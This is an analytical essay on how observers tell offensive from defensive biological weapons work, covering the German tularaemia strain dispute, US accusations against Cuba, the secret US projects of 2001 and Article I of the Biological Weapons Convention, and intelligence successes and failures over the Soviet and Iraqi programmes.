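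The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless judged publication tracking unreliable. Output rises and falls for many reasons, and scientists in some countries publish little to begin with. The databases of the time also had poor coverage of the countries that worried analysts most, especially of papers not written in English. A newer weapons programme might leave no gap in publications, because its scientists could rely on research that others had already published. Leitenberg notes that some ordinary biodefence research is classified too.

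The Office of Technology Assessment also cites the remarkably large number of Soviet papers on toxins in the 1970s and 1980s as a clue from the literature. A surge or a gap in publication can be informative, but only to someone who knows how much scientists in that field and country would normally publish. Without that baseline, an analyst can find any level of publication suspicious.

### The German strain

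In spring 2001 German media reported that the armed forces had made a dangerous bacterium resistant to antibiotics. It causes tularaemia, an infection that people can catch from animals such as hares. On 4 May Lippmann, Bulling-Schröter and colleagues (2001) raised this with the government in the parliamentary question *Wehrtechnische Forschung im Bereich Gentechnik und biologische Waffen*. The question itself contained much of the innocent explanation, since it described the strain as carrying a marker gene and a gene for a fluorescent protein, which lets researchers follow an infection inside cells.

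In June the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, charged that the military laboratories had crossed from defensive to offensive work. Leitenberg reports that the group gave at least four grounds. It cited the resistant strain, and it argued that all vaccine work is dual-use, since an attacker would want to vaccinate its own troops. It also said that research on botulinum toxin had included preparatory details for producing it in quantity, and that the laboratories' samples of dangerous microbes amounted to stocks.

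Leitenberg rejected the arguments about vaccines and samples outright. If they were sound, every defensive programme would count as offensive, because every one has samples and most want vaccines. He thought the other two arguments depended on why the scientists had done the work.

The strain turned out to have come from Sweden's defence research laboratory with the fluorescent gene and two resistance markers already in it. Biologists routinely use such markers to pick out the bacteria that carry a gene they want to study, and one of these two was just left over from earlier laboratory steps. In a later article, members of the Sunshine Project acknowledged that the method was widely used, and the group came to accept that "an aggressive intention by the Bundeswehr can surely be excluded". It still wanted the bacteria destroyed and vaccine development halted.

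Leitenberg's account of the strain's origin rests on a personal communication. He also argues that nobody would ever claim the Swedish laboratory was doing offensive work. This clears a project on the basis of the national programme's reputation, which is the reasoning he had called circular. The common use of the markers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one's opinion of Sweden. Leitenberg does not report how the botulinum question ended.

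The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. The Sunshine Project itself called the tularaemia work "a defensive project" with "obvious offensive applications". That is a claim about capability, and the strain's Swedish origin does not refute it. The claim that the laboratory had crossed over to offensive work was about purpose, and it failed once the observer knew why the markers were there. No published indicator list could have settled the question of purpose, because the lists omit antibiotic resistance, and the signs they do include, such as military funding and dangerous strains, would have fitted the laboratory whether or not the observer knew the explanation.

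Opposition members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, later asked the government whether anyone could separate offensive from defensive research. In its reply, published in the Bundestag's *Handhabung der B-Waffen-Thematik in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2002), the government offered no scientific test. It pointed to licensing and supervision, its discussion of research programmes with experts and parliament, and Germany's binding renunciation of biological weapons. It answered the charge about stocks on the basis of quantity, excluding from its definition of warfare agents the tiny reference samples that protective research needs. After the dispute it had briefed members of parliament and journalists at the military medical academy in Munich on 20 September 2001.

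In the 1980s, members of the Bundestag had asked the harder question of how an unbiased observer could tell that each individual project was defensive. The government's answer of 2002 is about whether the state running the projects can be trusted. That may be the best available answer, but it again relies on a judgement of the national programme rather than of each project.

### The accusation against Cuba

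On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, a US under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Carl Ford, the State Department's intelligence chief, had told the Senate almost the same thing in March. Neither offered evidence. Asked about the word "effort", Ford said that "program" would suggest something much more substantial than what the United States had seen. Bolton repeated the charge in 2004, but conceded that some of the intelligence came from sources of questionable access, reliability and motivation.

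Other officials told the *New York Times* that Cuba had been experimenting with anthrax and a few other pathogens. Leitenberg answered that the United States, Britain and Israel had all experimented with anthrax too. Unless the officials knew more about the Cuban experiments, such as their scale or a link to munitions, the experiments were no more a sign of offensive work in Cuba than in the United States.

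In 1996 Cuba described nine of its most representative institutes to a conference of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, and its annual declarations named four with high-containment laboratories. Two institutes were in both groups, so there were eleven in all. On 10 May 2002 Fidel Castro announced that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open. Leitenberg thought an international body should have sent professional teams to all eleven within 24 hours.

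Former US president Jimmy Carter toured one Cuban institute that month, apparently without technical staff. In October the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research organisation, arranged a three-day visit by a group that saw nine facilities, but just five of the eleven institutes. The visitors saw two of the four institutes with high-containment laboratories, which weakened their conclusions about how Cuba used such laboratories. One of the two they missed was the civil defence research centre, the only institute of the eleven whose name suggests defence work.

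The other four places the visitors saw were in neither Cuban document. Leitenberg guessed that these were the least likely to be doing anything illicit, but by his own account the group had asked to see one of them, at a hospital in Havana, because a leaked US Defense Department report had named an annex there as a suspected weapons site. The visitors were right to include it, though a short tour could not show much.

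The visit was not meant to be an inspection, and the group did not try to check the sites against a list of indicators. Even a thorough check would have covered only the places that Cuba had declared or agreed to show. The group spent three days at five of the eleven institutes without an inspection method, so its finding nothing should lower suspicion only slightly. The accusation had also given observers little reason to become more suspicious.

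Other governments' accusations have been no better supported. Cuba has accused the United States of biological attacks for decades, and Leitenberg reports that people outside Cuba universally regard the claims as fraudulent. In 2000 a member of China's Institute for Chemical Defense supported a charge against the United States by citing an interview with Hans Mark, a Pentagon research director, but the interview did not mention biological or chemical weapons research. In 2001 a US Defense Department study centre listed two nuclear-armed states among countries with biological warfare capabilities without mentioning any offensive activity by them. The entry for one cited only defensive research, a standard that would have put most NATO members on the list.

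### Grading a laboratory instead of accusing a state

All these accusations were judgements about whether a programme was offensive. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl and colleagues, would instead score each facility on the indicators that give the framework its name: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Technical risk covers dangerous agents that a facility cannot justify having or does not adequately contain. Oversight covers management and safety committees; negligence covers a lack of plans, risk assessments and staff vetting; and transparency covers openness to peer review and audits.

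An assessor would grade the facility on each indicator, from Tier 1 for strong safeguards and openness to Tier 4 for strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and could average the results. A Tier 4 grade could be grounds for a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope that states will tolerate such grades more easily than a finding of guilt, since a poor grade does not directly accuse anyone of making weapons.

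The INTENT scheme assumes that missing safeguards can imply offensive intent, which reverses part of the American list of 1993. That list counts dedicated safety staff and decontamination equipment as signs of a weapons facility. Both ideas make some sense, since a weapons plant needs protection from its own product and a reckless one may neglect it. But if either having or lacking safety equipment can suggest a weapons program, the equipment is unlikely to be good evidence of purpose.

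Averaging the scores can also make a weapons laboratory look better than an honest one. Suppose a weapons laboratory scores 4 for both technical risk and transparency, but is well run and keeps careful safety records, so it scores 1 on the other two measures. Its average is 2.5. An honest but underfunded public health laboratory that scores 2 for technical risk and 3 on everything else would average 2.75 and look worse. Letting one very strong sign, such as a munitions-filling line, override the average would prevent this.

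The scheme would still have improved both disputes. Critics of the German laboratory would have had to weigh the strain against published research aims and briefings to parliament. In the Cuban case, an accuser would have had to name a facility and say which indicator it failed, instead of attributing an "effort" to a whole country. But the six institutes that the visitors missed would have stayed ungraded, as would any secret site.

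Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that mixing safety with security can blur the line between an accident and a violation. They also expect states to fear espionage by auditors and to disagree over what counts as "sufficient oversight". Poorer countries might get bad grades because they lack money, so Bijl and colleagues want the scheme to come with help on safety standards. The scheme would also need trained auditors, data systems and agreed evaluation methods, none of which the Convention has.

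## Did the United States cross the line in its secret biodefence projects?

American officials never showed their evidence against Cuba, but outsiders had more to go on when judging the United States. In September 2001 journalists described three secret projects and officials confirmed much of the story, yet experts still disagreed about whether the work was lawful. One project, which copied a Soviet germ bomblet, probably broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The case against the other two is weaker, but the government left all three out of its annual declarations.

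### What the 1969 decision allowed

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), sent on 25 November 1969 to recipients including the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), set out President Richard Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. It dropped the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and renamed the biological half "The Biological Research Program". It allowed the study of offensive aspects on the only condition that the work be "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required", but did not specify which studies would qualify.

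The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later explained the reasons for the decision, in testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989* (1990). The United States could already threaten large populations with nuclear weapons, and biological weapons were cheap enough to give many more countries and groups the same power. The American programme was also developing a technology that others could easily copy, and it risked inspiring them to try. This last reason can also apply to defensive work that produces designs others could copy.

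In December 1975, after the Convention came into force, the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft issued guidelines on what it permitted. His list included protective clothing, detectors, decontamination and "vulnerability studies". In *Biological Threat Assessment* (October 2004), Tucker points out that Scowcroft did not authorise new pathogens or weaponisation techniques, and concludes that the later secret projects clearly exceeded the guidelines. "Clearly" is a little strong, because an official could have called a test of an enemy's bomblet a vulnerability study.

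By 1989 the government was publicly describing stricter limits. That year the Defense Department stated that its biological programme developed no weapons, "even defensive ones", and no new disease-causing organisms, and that all the work was unclassified. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, quotes this passage to show how much changed in the following decade. Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's infectious disease institute, told the Senate the same year that the Convention clearly prohibited work on the stability, dissemination and delivery of a biological weapon. The Defense Department had to clear his testimony, so it was probably more than a personal opinion.

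Rosenberg suggests several causes for the shift towards secrecy in the 1990s. UN inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme, Soviet defectors had described a much larger one, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had attempted biological attacks. These were good reasons to worry about attackers' methods, but the government did not tell the public that it had changed its limits. An observer in 2000 would still have been judging American laboratories by what officials had said in 1989.

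### The three projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), a front-page story in the *New York Times* on 4 September, revealed the projects. The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 because it feared that someone was selling Soviet-designed bomblets, miniature bombs that release germs as a mist. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy them. After its spies failed to obtain a bomblet, the CIA had a replica built, and the contractor Battelle tested how it dispersed a harmless stand-in for germs. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon.

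In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. It produced only harmless stand-ins for weapons agents. According to Leitenberg, the purpose was to see whether anyone would notice the equipment being bought or the plant being built or run. Bacchus therefore tested the indicators that intelligence services rely on. Pentagon officials said the project demonstrated how easily a terrorist or a hostile state could build a germ factory.

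Project Jefferson included a plan to remake a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The strain resisted Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon, which had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different vaccine, wanted to know whether that vaccine would work against the strain. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but never delivered one. The CIA drew up plans to make the strain, then hesitated because no specific report showed an adversary trying to turn it into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency took over in 2001. The Army's infectious disease institute had already declined to repeat the Soviet work because it might infringe the Convention.

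In September 2001, critics of Jefferson were judging a plan, although later accounts sometimes treat the strain as already made when the story appeared. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that day that no work on it was under way, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). Leitenberg reports that the Defense Department gave final approval in mid-October.

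Clarke also said that agencies had consulted each other heavily on all the work. But former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada factory to the White House and that nobody had ever briefed President Bill Clinton on the programmes. The White House learned of Clear Vision only after it had started. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which found the project lawful. Officials argued about it again after the tests and could not agree. The CIA ended the project in 2000 but still maintained that it was legal.

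### "Justified" and "designed"

The legal dispute depends on a difference between the two paragraphs of Article I. Paragraph 1, on agents and toxins, makes an exception for protective and other peaceful purposes, but paragraph 2, on weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" for hostile use, does not.

The CIA's lawyers concluded that the treaty permitted Clear Vision because the intent was defensive. An official in George W. Bush's administration told the *New York Times* that the treaty allowed research on both microbes and germ munitions for "protective or defensive purposes". That reading in effect applies the exception in paragraph 1 to paragraph 2. A State Department official objected that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

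Christian Enemark, a security scholar, develops the objection in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006). He argues that "designed" describes how an object is engineered, while "intended" describes what its user wants. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. Likewise, a copy of a Soviet bomblet is designed to spread disease even if its owner only wants to measure the cloud. Enemark adds that diplomats choose treaty language carefully, so the lack of an exception in paragraph 2 must mean something. The preamble supports this reading, since its aim is to "exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using biological agents as weapons.

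There is also a practical reason to treat the two paragraphs differently. Microbes have many peaceful uses, whereas most devices for spreading them as weapons have none. The critics Tucker cites argue that the ban on delivery systems must be unconditional, because a cheating state could otherwise collect every component of a weapon and call the work defensive. A draft code of conduct co-sponsored by Rosenberg adds that a state losing a war might use a weapon it had built for tests.

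The government's best textual argument is the phrase "for hostile purposes" in paragraph 2, which a lawyer could read as referring to the builder's intent. Critics can answer that the phrase distinguishes a bomblet from a medical inhaler, which also delivers biological material. The critics' reading is more convincing, because if the builder's intent decided the matter, a state could make complete biological bombs and comply with paragraph 2 for as long as it said they were for testing. But their reading has an awkward consequence too, since Enemark accepts that it would forbid a government museum from keeping an old bomblet.

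The missing fuse only slightly strengthens the CIA's case. Rosenberg reasons that the testers must have set the bomblet off somehow, so an external trigger probably replaced the fuse. Paragraph 2 also covers equipment and means of delivery, so a device might fall under the ban without being a complete weapon.

James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, has made conflicting statements about what it allows. In September 2001 he told the *New York Times* that research on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, and that the secret work as reporters described it was "foolish, but not illegal". Enemark, however, cites him as saying that the negotiators never meant to legitimise delivery devices for defensive purposes, because countries could then have built the components of an entire weapon. The first answer was a reaction to a journalist's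 summary, which may explain the difference. Even so, his conflicting statements about talks some thirty years earlier are weaker evidence than the treaty's text.

A 1990 American statute made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons, but its exception for protective purposes covers delivery systems as well as agents. Enemark thinks this may have led officials to believe that Clear Vision was legitimate. That belief would explain an honest mistake, but a country cannot loosen its treaty obligations by passing a domestic law.

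Enemark judges Clear Vision the most likely of the three to have broken the Convention, and its text supports him. He finds Bacchus "at best questionable", but it looks more defensible than that. Its small quantity of harmless material was easy to justify under paragraph 1. He suggests that the factory might count as equipment designed for hostile use under paragraph 2, but this is hard to reconcile with his own rifle example. If engineering features decide the matter, ordinary commercial equipment does not become a weapon because a Pentagon team wants to imitate a terrorist. Even if the assembled plant was a new design, it made material and did not deliver it.

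He considers Jefferson the closest to permissible, because the plan was to make a gram or less of an existing strain to test protection against it. On a stricter reading, a microbe that evades a vaccine has no peaceful purpose in any quantity. Alexander Gorbovsky, an official at Russia's Munitions Agency, took a similar view on 5 September, saying that "developing a new strain of anthrax would be a violation of the ban". But Russian scientists had made this strain first and had called their experiments peaceful, so if making it was a violation, Russia would have violated the ban too.

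Enemark is much stricter about microbes that nobody has yet made. He argues that unless there is evidence that an enemy has such an agent, a defender has no real threat to protect against, so creating the agent presumptively violates paragraph 1. This is a sensible rule, but applying it depends on intelligence that outsiders usually cannot see.

### Missing from the declarations

None of the three projects appeared in the annual declarations that members of the Convention agreed to exchange as a confidence-building measure. Washington had long presented its own declarations as a standard for others. Leitenberg found that they covered only some of the work by the Defense Department and its contractors. They left out the CIA, the Department of Energy, and three large aerosol test chambers, two in Maryland and one in Nevada.

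Leitenberg thinks the government was relying on the wording of a form that asks only about facilities devoting "a substantial proportion" of their resources to the national biodefence programme. Under that wording, a small project inside a large contractor might not have to be reported. A report of a November 2000 meeting between British and American military officials contained a more extreme claim, that relevant treaties, including the Convention, did not apply to the US Justice and Energy departments. Leitenberg calls this ludicrous, and he is right, because the Convention binds the whole state.

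The omissions broke a political commitment to openness, but they are weak evidence of an offensive programme. A state hiding an illegal weapon would leave the work off its declaration, but so would a state that feared revealing a gap in its vaccines. American officials said they kept the projects secret to avoid revealing such gaps. Anyone who accepts that explanation should allow that it may also apply to another country's incomplete declaration.

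Rosenberg also reported a more serious allegation, from a knowledgeable source, that the Army's Edgewood Arsenal had made hundreds of bomblets in the late 1990s. Hundreds would be much harder to explain as test items than a single replica. But the claim rests on one unnamed source and deserves the same caution as the unsupported charges against Cuba.

Other governments said little. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, wrote that European states stayed silent even though they had supported stronger enforcement of the treaty. At the talks in Geneva, Germany and Australia defended the American programme, while Iran and China criticised it mildly. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the story, and Rosenberg heard privately that sympathy for the United States had kept its allies from protesting. The muted response is therefore poor evidence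 that the allies thought the projects lawful.

### Would Washington have accepted this from another country?

Some of the officials who spoke to the *New York Times* doubted that the projects complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. They said that a model germ bomb, a germ factory and a more potent anthrax would together have drawn "vociferous protests" from Washington if a country it distrusted had been responsible. Tucker thinks the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation for the same work.

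The Department of Homeland Security set up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly to study threats in the laboratory. On 9 February 2004, the center's deputy director, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, spoke at a military pest control workshop in Florida. One of his slides summarised the threat assessment work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same words would describe an offensive programme. In Salon's *Crossing the line on bioweapons?* (2004), three arms control experts warned that the plan might violate the treaty and encourage other countries to do the same.

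In August 2005 the State Department reported that China "maintains some elements of an offensive BW capability", in violation of the Convention. As evidence, it cited studies that Chinese military scientists had published since 1993 on the stability of airborne bacteria, models of virus aerosols and the detection of airborne viruses. It warned that such techniques could apply to offensive weapons. Enemark saw a double standard, because Korch's list of topics for the new American centre had included "aerosol dynamics".

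He was right about the papers. Anyone developing germ detectors or masks needs such studies, so they have a likelihood ratio near 1 whichever country publishes them. The Chinese scientists had also published theirs, while the United States had kept Clear Vision secret. The State Department may have had classified evidence about China that justified a higher prior, but then its conclusion rested on that evidence, and the papers added almost nothing.

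Independent evidence about the two countries could justify different levels of suspicion, but the American record had flaws too. In 1975 it emerged that the CIA had disobeyed Nixon's order to destroy biological stocks and had kept small amounts of many agents and toxins. Under the strict reading of paragraph 2, the builder's reputation should not matter when judging delivery devices.

The argument has continued, with the United States and China each asking the other for trust that it would not give in return. According to a 2025 article that Portside reposted, American officials asked their Chinese counterparts about neurotoxin research during talks that had been going well. A former US defence official recalled that China responded by claiming that the United States ran its own biological weapons programmes, and broke off the talks. In 2020 Chinese officials alleged that the US Army had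 released the COVID-19 virus in Asia, which the United States strongly denied.

### The case for threat assessment

Defenders of this research compare it to testing a bulletproof vest, which requires a bullet. Leitenberg replies that bullets already exist and no treaty prohibits them. His objection is strong against inventing new pathogens but weaker against the Project Jefferson plan, because someone else had already made the pathogen.

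Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, call such work a critical component of national biodefence. They argue that with good threat assessments, governments would know which dangers to prepare for first and which countermeasures to develop and buy. Without laboratory evidence, officials would have to make these choices from scattered intelligence and guesswork.

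Jefferson had the strongest defensive justification. The United States was vaccinating its armed forces against anthrax, and a published experiment had suggested that one strain might defeat a vaccine. The paper could not show whether the strain would defeat the American vaccine, which differed from the Russian one, and Russia had not sent the sample. Bacchus also answered a useful question, because a government that relies on spotting secret factories should know whether it can. The case for Clear Vision is weaker. Rosenberg doubts that the results would have changed any defence, since planners ought to assume the worst about a bomblet attack. That dismisses the results too quickly, because no government can afford to prepare for the worst case everywhere, but the CIA never publicly explained what decision the tests would inform.

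Tucker mainly objects to research on threats that nobody has yet produced. Defenders are likely to imagine the weapons they would build themselves, and may guess wrongly about an enemy's choices. He also thinks officials credited terrorists with skills far beyond the crude efforts known at the time. The research could help create the danger that defenders were studying, because a new pathogen could leak, an insider could steal it, or rival states might start similar work out of fear.

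Tucker would allow tests of existing drugs and vaccines against engineered pathogens that other countries had already developed, if the president specially authorised the tests and several agencies reviewed them. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed threat analysis at Homeland Security, described a similar limit in 2004. He said the new centre would not enhance organisms for "'what-if' type studies", but might have to evaluate a danger if validated information showed that somebody had created it. Tucker and Parker therefore disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests, and mainly over who would check that the information was good enough. Under the existing rules, each agency judged its own compliance with the Convention, and its lawyers worked for the same agency that wanted the project to go ahead.

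*Structuring Biodefense* (Okutani, 2007), a doctoral history of the American programme, offers evidence against secrecy. The secret programme of 1941 to 1969 produced weapons but few medical defences, while the unclassified programme that followed improved vaccines and treatments without any classified offensive work beside it. But the earlier programme was trying to build an arsenal, so its goals may explain its neglect of medicine better than its secrecy does. Still, the later programme shows that a country can make progress on defence in the open.

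### What openness could have changed

Leonard thought the projects should have been public from the start, so that scientists could examine them and other countries could see that the United States was acting with a "clean heart". Tucker proposed that the annual declarations cover every project, even classified ones, but omit technical details that could help an attacker. A declaration of Jefferson, for example, could have mentioned the published Russian paper, the vaccine question and the tiny quantity planned, which would have given observers the main facts they needed to apply paragraph 1.

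Openness would have done less to resolve doubts about Clear Vision, because the bomblet would have raised the same legal question even if it had been declared. But the CIA would have had to defend its reading of "designed" to other members of the convention before building the replica, and it might have chosen another way to study the threat. Because the project was secret, the government's lawyers settled the question among themselves.

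Officials had a serious reason for secrecy, because declarations and inspections could show enemies where the United States was vulnerable. Several told the *New York Times* that the need to protect such projects was a significant reason for rejecting the draft protocol that summer. Clarke denied this, and said the protocol would have made biodefence very hard. The draft went well beyond written declarations. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, it included visits to randomly selected declared facilities and short-notice investigations of suspected ones. A government could reasonably reject those visits and still list its projects. Rosenberg notes that after the *New York Times* story the Pentagon declared that no critical information had been lost, which suggests that a brief public description would have done little harm.

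The new centre showed that partial openness can make suspicion worse. Korch's slides were online as late as April 2004, but the official link was dead by the time Leitenberg, Leonard and the former weapons inspector Richard Spertzel published *Biodefense crossing the line* that May. Readers could still find an unofficial copy, which listed activities that fitted a weapons programme without the reasons for each or the limits that Parker described later that year. CISSM's *U.S Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, attributes the controversy partly to how little the public knew about the way officials chose and carried out the research. In 2007 Kahn was still asking in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether the committee reviewing the work had any outside members and whether anyone could obtain its minutes.

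## How often have judgements about biological programmes been right?

The American projects of 2001 were unusual because officials confirmed most of the facts, and only their meaning was disputed. Governments have more often denied everything, and observers' suspicions have then been right about half the time. In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Paxton and Yassif cite a study that counted 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

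These figures do not measure the accuracy of any intelligence service, since a suspicion can be anything from a formal accusation to a rumour. The study also included real programmes only if somebody had suspected them at some point, which makes it look as if none were ever missed. If five more states ran programmes that no outsider ever suspected, observers would have caught 23 out of 28, or 82%. The true number of missed programmes is unknown.

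Carus (2018) notes in *Biological Weapons*, a briefing from the US National Defense University, that most state programmes were small and short-lived, and that outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended.

### The Soviet programme

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. When the US government raised the outbreak with the Soviet government in March 1980, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. This was believable because anthrax was common in the region's livestock and infected meat does cause outbreaks. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 to present the meat explanation, and the biologist Matthew Meselson still found it plausible.

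Meselson changed his mind because of evidence the KGB had failed to remove. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In 1993 they and their American colleagues described 42 victims whose injuries were typical of people who had breathed in anthrax, not eaten it. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk and worked out where the patients had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the first cases.

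A leak upwind would nearly always produce that pattern and tainted meat hardly ever would, so the map was very strong evidence of a leak. It was weaker evidence of an offensive programme, because defensive laboratories can also have accidents.

The best evidence of purpose came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, one of the network's senior managers, defected to the United States in 1992. The two men had held different posts and left three years apart, so their accounts corroborated each other. Alibek's claims about particular projects, such as the one at VECTOR, are harder to confirm.

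According to the US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed on 11 April 1992 that a Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

The US government told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, eight years before Yeltsin admitted it. But Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that the United States "grossly underestimated" the extent of Soviet work as the Cold War neared its end. The programme lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. A former director of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure to assess it accurately the most significant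 American intelligence failure of the Cold War. A simple count of right and wrong verdicts would still record the case as a success, because the accusation of a violation was correct.

### Programmes that outsiders missed

Cross and Carus report that during the Second World War, Allied intelligence overestimated how advanced Germany's biological weapons were. Hitler had forbidden offensive work, although the SS pursued some in defiance of his orders. The Allies made the opposite mistake about Japan. They seem to have had no idea of the extent of its programme, even though Japan was using the weapons in China.

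The SS project is a problem for definitions that equate a programme with government policy. The US State Department defines a state biological warfare programme as a "leadership-approved effort", which would exclude work that a ministry or security service hid from its own leaders. In such a case, even a source close to the head of government might truthfully report that no programme existed.

Small programmes run by security services have been the hardest to find. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents covertly against guerrillas, and outsiders usually did not notice at the time. Much of what the public knows about the South African programme comes from hearings the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held in 1998, after apartheid. A few dozen people working inside an existing laboratory need no conspicuous factory or specially trained troops, so the strongest indicators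 on the 1993 lists would not appear.

Cross was the US deputy national intelligence officer responsible for biological weapons analysis. He and Carus doubt that states could do much better today. They argue that intelligence services are good at detecting buildings, equipment and military exercises, but that research on biological weapons looks almost the same as civilian science. They think the services remain largely unable to find covert programmes, especially small ones.

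### How inspectors caught Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its biological weapons and sent inspectors, known as UNSCOM, to check. Western governments had suspected a programme before the war but did not know about its main production plant, al-Hakam, which coalition aircraft never bombed. Iraq first denied having a programme, then in August 1991 admitted to some military research, which it called defensive. It told the inspectors that al-Hakam made animal feed.

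The inspectors made their breakthrough by studying purchases. Records from foreign suppliers showed that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow microbes. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals. But according to UNSCOM, the country's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes had disappeared without a credible explanation.

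Growth medium is as dual-use as any item on the 1993 lists, and owning some is not evidence of a weapons programme, because every hospital laboratory has it. But a hospital system or defensive laboratory would be unlikely to buy enough to last two centuries. The inspectors were in effect applying the quantity part of the general purpose criterion. They could do this because the Security Council had given them the right to demand records and enter sites. The Biological Weapons Convention does not give anyone that right.

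On 1 July 1995 inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents at al-Hakam, but Iraq still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. His defection led Iraq to concede that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. Iraq also handed over a large collection of documents. Iraq had admitted production before Kamel left, although later accounts often credit him with exposing the whole programme.

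### How suspicion of Iraq went wrong in 2003

American intelligence agencies judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Much of the case rested on reports of germ factories mounted on trucks. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, presented these reports to the UN Security Council as fact, and the United States and its allies invaded the following month.

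The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no sign that Iraq had done any military biological work after 1996. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991 and 1992. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The story of the trucks came almost entirely from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, whom the agencies code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed nearly a hundred reports to the Americans, who did not interview him before the war. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up. The estimate cited other human sources in support, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and nobody had withdrawn his reports.

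Analysts were therefore counting one man's story many times. The Soviet and Iraqi cases both relied on insiders, Pasechnik and Curveball, whose claims outsiders could not easily check. The cases differed in how well those claims were corroborated. Alibek and the Russian government later confirmed much of Pasechnik's account, but Curveball's only corroboration was worthless.

The earlier success against Iraq made the later mistake more likely. Analysts had missed al-Hakam in 1991, and they knew Iraq had lied for four years. They had good reason to start out thinking Iraq probably still had biological weapons, but they did not revise that view enough when new evidence came in. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections, some at sites suggested by American intelligence, without finding a biological weapon or a mobile factory. Many officials in Washington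 took this as evidence that Iraq hid things well. American officials also cited Kamel's defection to show what Iraq had once concealed, without mentioning that he had told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

People who expected a particular answer could misread even physical objects. In May 2003 the CIA announced that two trailers found in Iraq were probably mobile germ factories. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons.

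### What Moscow believed about Washington

The Soviet Union's own judgement of the United States was at least as bad. Soviet officers did not believe that Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, and some of those who ran the Soviet programme thought American biodefence was a cover for offensive work. This belief, which Alibek recalled sharing, helped to keep the Soviet programme going. He said he stopped believing it after touring American sites in 1991, during the exchange of visits among Britain, Russia and the United States.

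Moscow had some grounds for suspecting that the United States still had a secret biological programme, including the small stocks that the CIA had kept against Nixon's orders. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Moscow that such a programme existed. If his account is right, the Americans helped to create the misperception they later feared, and what should have been good evidence misled Soviet analysts.

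The belief was also useful to the people who held it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side of the Soviet programme, and the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who championed its scientific side, both wanted the work to continue. An American threat was their best argument for it. Cross and Carus make a similar point about the wartime American programme, writing that officials accepted poorly sourced reports of German biological work to justify a programme they already wanted. Nobody can now say how much the Soviet programme owed to real fear and how much to the ambitions of its managers.

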